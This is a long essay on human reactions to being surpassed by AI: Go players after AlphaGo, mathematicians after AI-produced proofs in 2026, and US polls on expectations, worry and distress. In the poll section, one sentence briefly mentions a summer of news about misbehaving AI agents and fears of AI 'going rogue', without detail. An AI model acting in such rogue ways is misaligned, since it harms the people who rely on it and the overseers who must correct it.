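DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4 games to 1 in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that many experts had thought such a win was a decade away. In the second game AlphaGo played the now famous Move 37, which commentators at first took for a mistake. Lee said afterwards that the match "made me question human creativity" and that he needed to study Go more.

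Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and told the news agency Yonhap that he was quitting because he could not beat AI. Even as the best human player, he would have been second to a machine. His loss was almost entirely one of rank, since no program had taken his place in tournaments and he could still earn a living from the game. He was also 36, an age at which most Go champions are past their best, so AI may not have been the whole reason.

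Most professionals kept playing and got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The player's score for a move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the chance of winning is 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the player's, the player scores 97.

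These scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also became more inventive. In each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that it now came earlier than the previous trend would suggest. The new moves improved most:

| Type of move | Change in score after superhuman AI | Compared with familiar moves, before | Compared with familiar moves, after |
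|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | +0.60 | | |
| New | +1.11 | 0.61 lower | 0.09 lower |

Before 2016, departing from known sequences of moves lowered a player's chances of winning by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with following them. Afterwards, the difference was almost zero.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves, and found that memory can't explain all of the improvement. Scores rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has seen before, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the record, so that copying one of them no longer counted as playing a new move. Players therefore seem to have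 learned something they could apply for themselves.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the change. However, the timing makes other causes hard to believe. The study also judged play using the same kind of program the players learned from, which might bias the results towards that program's style, but nothing stronger exists to check them against.

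Choi, Kang and colleagues' *The dual edges of AI* (2025) gives a less positive account of the same period. It examines the standard corner openings in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The opening that became the most popular had almost never appeared before the first strong public program came out in February 2017. Soon afterwards it made up 18.7% of all corner openings played. The four most common openings had made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, and their share then jumped to as much as 37%.

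Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure from economics that adds up the squares of each opening's share and is higher when a few openings dominate. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if players had gone from choosing among 200 equally popular openings to choosing among 20.

Play can become both more novel and more uniform, since Choi and colleagues look at one corner at a time, while Shin and colleagues look at the whole sequence of moves. Players who use the same few corner openings can still combine them in ways nobody has tried. They also now spend less time on the opening and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare with a machine.

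The best players changed their openings the most. By 2021, ten openings made up 66.8% of the openings played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs give a move and a number but no reasons, so a player needs a lot of skill to learn from them.

### What players say about copying

Lee says that he learned Go as an art and that it has become a mind sport. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says in an MIT Technology Review article by Michelle Kim, quoted by the forum user towforce (2026). Another professional says that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that nobody can compete professionally without AI any more, and that players train to reproduce its moves as closely as they can. Others in the game think there is still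 room for invention. More women are also rising through the ranks, because anyone can now train with AI, the strongest player in the world.

dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives a figure that sounds like evidence of copying: the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same choice as AI more than 37% of the time. But Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the early moves in their records, most of which date from before AlphaGo, matched KataGo's. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but strong players often agreed with the machine before it existed. The fall in the variety of openings is better evidence for Lee's complaint.

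Although Lee retired, he writes in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match. He gives no figures, and he was writing for the blog of Google, which owns DeepMind.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI, and in 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI. Wikipedia's editors decide which problems count as famous, but that can't explain a change this large.

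| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry that had been open for 80 years |
| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproves the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with Claude Fable |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down into impossible infinities |
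| 6 October | OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| 24 November | OpenAI proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4 |

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems. The philosopher Kasirzadeh counts another from late October, which Pagel leaves out.

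*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. By the company's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The 372 include 90 of the 500 open problems that AIs ranked as the most important in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the three researchers consider normal for work at this level.

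The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that it concerns prime numbers, which look random individually but as a group never stray far from an expected pattern. Hundreds of published results assume it is true. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

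Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Nobody has read all of the code. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, but called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). It ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

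### What mathematicians are grieving for

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2022, said, "They have annihilated my field of research." *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that he cried on the night of the October release and woke his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who also cried, described days of disorientation, days of exhilaration and "enormous grief".

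Strogatz explained his grief with a letter from Archimedes, who wrote to a fellow mathematician more than two thousand years ago that later people would discover theorems he had missed. Strogatz feels that the letter is addressed to people like himself, and fears that AI is ending the conversation. This loss is different from being beaten, because people can value taking part in a conversation even as minor figures. But AI still draws on some mathematicians' work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes being stunned, rather than bereft, when he found a favourite trick of his, from two papers he had inspired or written, used in the AI's solutions to two completely different problems.

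Others feel less needed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Nicholas Williams, writing for Proofs and Prompts, thinks understanding is still the point of mathematics but is sad that solving problems no longer marks someone as a mathematician. Henry Bradford worries that bright students may no longer see a reason to begin the years of work it takes before they can contribute anything.

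Students also have practical fears. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left university mathematics for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's reporter watched the audience interrupt every slide with angry questions.

Some of the anger is about how OpenAI behaved. Henry Wilton points out that mathematicians built up their open problems over generations, and that these problems give them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. OpenAI used up hundreds in a day, named no authors, and did not submit the papers to journals. A more considerate company could have avoided much of this anger, though not what Aaronson describes, so not all the distress is a response to being surpassed.

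### Kevin Buzzard's case against grieving

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes the use of Lean, had a long-running project to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Anthropic completed one first. Yet soon afterwards, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he says that he wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics.

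He sorts his unhappy colleagues by the stages of grief. He puts the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. Its members promise not to publish what AI produces and can also choose to stop using it in research. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, is a member and says he will "die on that hill". The anger stage includes some of the essays on the Proofs and Prompts website. The bargaining stage includes an advisory group of senior mathematicians, who asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to help fund the work of understanding the results. The depression stage includes a postdoctoral researcher who is thinking of leaving and a doctoral student who was stuck on a step until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt.

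The scheme is humane, but it makes disagreement look like a symptom of grief. Scholze does not deny that AI can prove theorems, but he refuses to use it, as a person might refuse to eat meat. The advisory group is negotiating over something the companies could actually grant. Buzzard accepts that many of these colleagues would say they are not grieving.

Buzzard thinks that a few years ago, many mathematicians would have agreed that the top prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now they say that the prizes reward understanding. Critics on social media call this moving the goalposts, and it does resemble Santoro and Monin's finding that people who had read about AI rated other human qualities more highly. Buzzard replies that mathematicians valued understanding long before AI threatened to outdo them. William Thurston argued for the importance of human understanding in a famous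 1994 essay, and experts have long known that prize-winning proofs bring new ideas as well as a result.

Scholze gives an example that supports this. Mathematicians compete to find elliptic curves, a kind of equation, with as high a "rank" as possible. The people who found one of rank 29 also explained geometrically where it came from. The recent curves of rank 30 and 31 came as bare equations, and Scholze says that "we didn't *learn* anything really." So both sides are partly right. Mathematicians valued understanding before 2026, but they mention it much more often now that theorems are easy to produce.

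Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls understanding the real product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs merely the residue of that work. On this view, mathematicians are worried about the wrong loss. But Sauer warns against retreating to whatever still looks human, because there will be less and less of it.

That warning applies to understanding too. People have to understand mathematics for themselves, but they still need explanations, which a person or a machine could write. If AI learns to explain its proofs well, people could enjoy more mathematics than ever while needing fewer mathematicians. This has partly begun. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, used to face a 500-page textbook whenever he needed a method from another field. AI now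 points him to the part he needs, and he feels more motivated to read it.

### What is left for a mathematician to do

Pagel says AI has created one new job, which is finding the links between branches of mathematics hidden in the Riemann proof. Its 17 million lines almost certainly contain new ones, but nobody knows where. Experts have already done this for at least one result from October, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Pagel also says that people contribute to the new discoveries by framing the question and steering, while teams of AI agents try out strategies. That role may not last either, just as it did not last for the amateurs who won at freestyle chess and were good at steering.

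The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, defends a more hopeful view in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), which contrasts two ideas of how mathematics advances. On the "checklist model", progress means proving the items on a list of major problems, so an AI that can prove them all has more or less completed mathematics. On the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends on human purposes and experience. On this view, the list is only something people drew up fairly recently, and what they want from mathematics can change.

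This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics is over, but it reassures mathematicians only if AI stays poor at choosing questions. Toby Ord thinks it still is. Kasirzadeh doesn't dismiss the distress, and cites the doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis" in July, before most of the results had appeared. Logan Graves, a philosopher of mathematics, expects mathematicians to become something like priests and then monks, who keep up a practice for its own sake.

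In *What's not new*, Shalit (2026) argues that the crisis is an old one. Hardly anyone outside a small circle has ever cared about a typical pure mathematician's theorems, he writes, so mathematicians should have asked themselves decades ago why they bother. This is partly convincing, because people who had already accepted being of little use to the world have less to lose when a machine makes them less useful still. But the few colleagues in that circle did care, and AI now competes for their attention.

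### Whose reactions these are

None of these people speak for mathematicians in general. Journalists look for those who are visibly upset, and people with mild feelings rarely write essays about them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, lists enthusiasm, intimidation, concern and indifference among the common reactions, but indifference is almost absent from the published statements.

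No representative survey of mathematicians, their students or their departments seems to have appeared yet. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invited colleagues to answer open questions about their feelings and circumstances, but says it is not a rigorous survey. One reader replied that they were confused about what people think "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions". In November theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to an anonymous poll open only to people who have published in a mathematics journal within five years. This excludes passers-by but also many recent graduates, whose careers are the most exposed. Participants choose which statements to answer and can see how others have voted, so this poll too will give only a rough picture.

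### How far these cases carry over

Chess and Go are contests between people, and players can ban machines because nobody else needs the result. A theorem is equally true whoever proves it, and other people may want to use it. The Association for Human Mathematics is in effect trying to give mathematics a rule like the ban on machines in chess. Its members can keep the pleasure and difficulty of the work under such a rule, but universities and governments that pay for results have no obvious reason to wait for people to produce them. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits that he fears for his job but still argues against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

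Players can also start a new game after a loss, as Lee could the morning after AlphaGo beat him. But a mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for twenty years loses that problem when an AI settles it. Yates compares the Riemann proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the window has vanished. He also calls it mathematics' Move 37, but Go players could learn from Move 37 within minutes by looking at the board. Mathematicians may improve as Go players did if they get proofs they can study, but they won't learn much from a quarter of a million pages of slop.

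In some ways, mathematics is a better guide than games to what would happen if AI surpassed human thinking generally. Most professions exist to produce something other people need, and mathematics partly does too. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks what is happening to mathematicians may be an early warning for people in many other jobs (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). But few people love their work as mathematicians love theirs. An accountant whose software takes over the tax returns might mind losing the work far less than a mathematician would, and mind losing the income far more.

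All three groups also had other work they could turn to. Ono joined a company, the postdoctoral researcher can look for another career, and Kasparov went into politics and writing. No group has yet faced AI that removed most of these alternatives at once.

First reactions are also a poor guide. Choi and colleagues' figures show that Go professionals rebuilt their openings within about a year of getting a strong program, but most of the mathematicians quoted here spoke within days or weeks of a shock. Lee's view has shifted several times in ten years. He resolved to study harder in 2016, gave up in 2019, praised AI's contribution to the game in 2024, and said in 2026 that Go as he had learned it was no longer an art.

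## Public expectations and the effects foreseen for society

Few people have seen AI overtake them at their life's work, as mathematicians did in 2026, but pollsters have asked large samples of the public what they expect from AI and how they feel about it. Nearly all the figures below come from the United States, and most date from before November 2026, when forecasters moved their dates to 2027 and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

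### What people expect AI to do

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to the American public and to its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report the answers:

| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
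| AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, describes two polls that asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company used it that way. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll.

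The 39% figure excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12–21% of the public sample, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to 31–34%. Morning Consult also used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser (2026) warns in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that such panels can produce badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

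When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%. OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem earlier that month, which may have changed some minds, but the survey can't show why people answered differently.

The public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but expect different things of the technology. The staff's daily work with AI is a reason to take their views seriously, but their 91% is not a neutral expert forecast, because their work suits AI unusually well and they have a stake in its success.

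Many Americans apparently expect AI to match a Nobel Prize winner before it can do most of their own job. They may overrate the difficulty of their own work, but their expectation also fits AI's uneven record in 2026.

### What people expect to happen to human abilities

In the spring 2026 survey that produced its mid-century dates for AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts, its superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect people's abilities over the next 20 years.

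| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | Not given | 36.9% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

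Slightly more of the public expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions (39%) than expected them to get better. The answers may depend on whether someone imagines a person working with AI or without it. Drivers with satellite navigation, for example, find more addresses than they did before they had it, but may find fewer if they lose it. An expert who imagined people working with AI and a member of the public who imagined them working without it could give opposite answers without disagreeing.

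The panel also answered a question about creative thinking, but the institute's summary gives no figures for it. In a 2025 Pew survey of Americans, 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% thought it would make them better, according to HispanicAd's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*.

Frequent AI users are not much more hopeful. Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* reports that among Americans who use AI daily, 46% expect it to make people better at solving problems and 39% expect better decisions. However, 53% expect people to get worse at relationships, while 12% expect them to get better.

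Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked Americans how dealing with AI would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. 9% expected mostly good changes, 25% expected mostly bad ones, 41% expected a fairly even mixture, and 20% said they didn't know.

### Jobs, catastrophe and being surpassed

Pew has the longest series of answers to a single question about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered:

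| Year | More excited | Both equally | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Public concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since. AI improved greatly over the next three years, so concern does not rise in step with what AI can do. But averages can hide changes within groups. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that concern among young adults has kept climbing.

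Other pollsters get similar results. Roser compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples, including Gallup's from May 2026, in which 9% chose the positive answer, and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. But a person who is "more concerned than excited" might be worried about a job, human survival, being outclassed or something else entirely, such as fake videos. More specific questions separate some of these worries:

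| Worry | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | US adults, June 2026 (Pew) | 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 |
| Catastrophe | US adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University, cited by Roser) | 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Being surpassed | US chatbot users, May 2026 (Elon University) | 56% think AI models are smarter than they are; 7% often feel obsolete |

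The share of people who worry about catastrophe depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to mark those that worried them personally. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Fewer than half worried about AI "going rogue", and more feared its use by criminals, by terrorists and for surveillance. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about the threat to human survival, which prompted them to consider something they might not have brought up themselves. Its poll also came almost a year later, after a summer of news about misbehaving AI agents.

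Even questions about policy can combine several fears. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans said this in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. Someone could think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or because they worry about people losing control of it.

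Pollsters ask least about the feeling of being surpassed. But it comes up when people describe their worries in their own words, as tens of thousands of Claude users did for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A South Korean software engineer said that "humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." An Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts wondered about losing the ability to read them without help, and added, "Thinking was the last frontier." Anthropic chose these remarks because they were interesting, so they don't show how common the feeling is.

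### How much distress people report

Someone can tell a pollster that AI concerns them and then not think about it for a month. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, came closer to measuring distress. Their Elon University poll in May 2026 covered 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 who use chatbots. It asked the users how often certain words described their feelings about AI:

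| Feeling | Always or very often |
|---|---|
| Curious | 45% |
| Smart | 32% |
| Optimistic | 28% |
| Empowered | 23% |
| Anxious | 13% |
| Threatened | 9% |
| Obsolete | 7% |
| Useless | 5% |

56% of users said AI models were smarter than they were and only 7% often felt obsolete, so at least 49% believed AI was smarter and did not often feel obsolete. This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can believe a machine is smarter than they are without being very troubled by it. It fits the experiments in which people who lost a job compared themselves less with a robot than with another person.

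This evidence has limits. Rainie and Anderson put these questions only to chatbot users, and people who find AI upsetting may avoid chatbots. Respondents may have taken "smarter" to mean little more than "knows more facts". Nearly all of them still had employers, friends or families who needed them. Small percentages can also represent many people. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the previous week, and 7% of that group is more than ten million people.

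People were much more pessimistic about others than about themselves. Among users, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said AI had worsened it, but 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. Both judgements could be wrong. METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own performance, and people know others' habits mostly from the news.

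Psychologists who study anxiety about AI, like pollsters, have difficulty separating different fears. One established questionnaire, the AI Anxiety Scale, covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, misuse or malfunction, and humanlike machines, so a retired person who finds robots creepy and a translator who is losing clients could get the same total score.

None of these figures measures illness. A clinician would also ask how long the anxiety had lasted, whether it disturbed the person's sleep, work or relationships, and whether AI had caused it or was only the latest worry of an already anxious person. Clinicians' reports about patients who fear becoming obsolete, or who have read that superintelligence may arrive next year, can show how severe such distress gets but not how common it is, because most people who worry never see a clinician.

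### The effects that people foresee

Elon University's centre has also collected predictions from people who work on or write about technology. It canvassed 301 of them in early 2025, according to Boston Global Forum's *The ‘father of the internet’, World Leader in AIWS* (2025), and in 2026 hundreds more answered a question about how people could stay resilient as AI takes on a larger role. Their essays are opinions, and the writers are not a random sample of experts. Those who wrote in 2026 were also asked to name "new vulnerabilities", which encourages worried answers. Of the 197 essayists who told the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) how they had written their replies, 26% said a language model had helped at least somewhat.

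**Deference to AI.** In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, the analyst Daniel Rasmus says AI unobtrusively becomes part of ordinary software, where it suggests, summarises and drafts. He says people come to treat it as the default source of truth without anyone deciding that they should. The author Maggie Jackson blames a natural preference for ease, which companies encourage by making their products as easy to use as possible.

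Deferring to AI can be sensible, which is why it is hard to resist. Suppose an AI gives the right advice 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 85% of the time. If the person checks the advice and catches two in five of its mistakes, the two together are right 97% of the time. If the person stops practising and can no longer catch any, the result falls to 95%, which is still much better than the person could do without AI. The lost skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or makes a kind of mistake that only a practised person would notice. In the same collection, the futurist Jamais Cascio makes the related point that resilience depends on having backup abilities for when a system fails.

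There is some evidence that people already defer to AI. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 51% felt at least sometimes that they were being lazy. But 66% said they checked AI's answers against other sources.

To test the fear of becoming dependent on AI, Anthropic asked people how disrupted they would feel if it became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. So most of the people who feared dependency were not yet dependent themselves, and some of the most dependent people were not worried.

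**Less reason to study.** Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides digital tools for clinical research, predicts that society will stop valuing people who get ahead through "education or grit". Learning a hard subject takes years of effort before it brings any benefit, and much of that benefit is a good job and other people's respect. If students expect AI to do the work better by the time they graduate, they can expect less of both for the same effort. The mathematician Henry Bradford had the same worry about bright students.

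The available figures suggest that AI makes people more motivated to learn. Among chatbot users, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, 5% said it had worsened it, and 77% used chatbots for informal learning. But looking things up out of curiosity is much easier than spending four years on an engineering degree. Anthropic also found that teachers who use Claude were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably among their students.

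The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh, writing in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Heart & Soul*, expects AI to dominate decisions in hospitals, courts, schools and laboratories. These institutions judge people by procedures and results, and AI learns from more cases than any professional could see in a lifetime. An institution that values accurate prediction will therefore shift authority from professionals to the system that predicts best.

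*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults in Pew's June survey are uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. Most people accept AI's help with some medical tasks but want a human to review what it does.

Many people already consult AI privately about their health. In the Elon poll, 49% of chatbot users said AI had played a role in managing a medical condition. Doctors could therefore keep the legal authority to decide while their patients increasingly ask AI first and come to them for a second opinion.

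Rainie and Anderson asked Americans to choose between two statements about how AI will affect people's sense of purpose. A majority, 64%, chose the statement that AI will undermine it "by replacing human beings in most tasks", while 36% chose the statement that AI will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. Respondents had to pick one, so many of the people counted on either side might have said "a bit of both". The statements also differ in how much AI takes over, since losing most tasks is a bigger change than losing routine ones.

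Day says the loss could happen even to someone with enough money, because people are social animals and will conclude that they do not matter if they keep hearing that AI will replace their work and creativity. She expects societies that put the group first to cope better than individualistic ones. Cascio foresees a duller outcome, a "world of getting by" in which AI is just good enough, entertainment is plentiful and most people get used to things they once found distressing.

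Some of the essayists hope that people will turn towards one another, but mostly they recommend this rather than predict it. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection, sees strong forces working against it. AI companions attract lonely people, and AI help is available at once, so a student who would have asked a classmate or a neighbour asks a chatbot and never gets to know the person. She recommends more time face to face, because AI can replace online contact more easily than contact in person. Some contributors to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* predict that many people will prefer an AI as a life partner, because they won't have to give it anything in return.

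When Anthropic asked Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that 47% expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors and only 10% expect it to improve them. These answers suggest there will be demand for human contact, but people often choose convenience over what they say they value.

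The case for craft rests partly on the experiments in which people thought less of art when it was labelled as AI-made. If that preference lasts, a handmade table or a live concert could become more valuable as machine-made work becomes cheap. Jackson sees early signs of a taste for difficulty, such as universities returning to oral exams. But universities are also trying to stop students cheating with AI, so this may have little to do with taste.

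### Whether early dates change people's choices

A person who believed the forecasts for 2027 might drop out of a long degree, change career or stop paying into a pension. The surveys described here mostly measure expectations and feelings, and they don't track what people do next. Rainie and Anderson's poll comes closest to tracking behavior. Among chatbot users, 44% said AI had played a role in improving their job skills, 34% in a change of career and 29% in a major financial decision. These people used AI to help with a choice, which doesn't show that a forecast about AI led them to make it.

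The postdoctoral researcher who is thinking of leaving mathematics is a clearer case of AI affecting a career, but that researcher is reacting to what AI has already done, not to a predicted date for when it will surpass human thinking.

To measure the effect of forecasts, researchers could show some randomly chosen students a forecast for 2027 and others one for 2050, then compare their course choices and savings a year later. They would need to examine individual differences as well as the average, because the same forecast can push people in opposite directions. Someone who expects to lose a job in 2028 has a reason to save more, while someone who expects either abundance or catastrophe by then has a reason to save less. Among the general public, any effect by the summer of 2026 was probably small, since only 5% of American workers thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their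 job by 2030.
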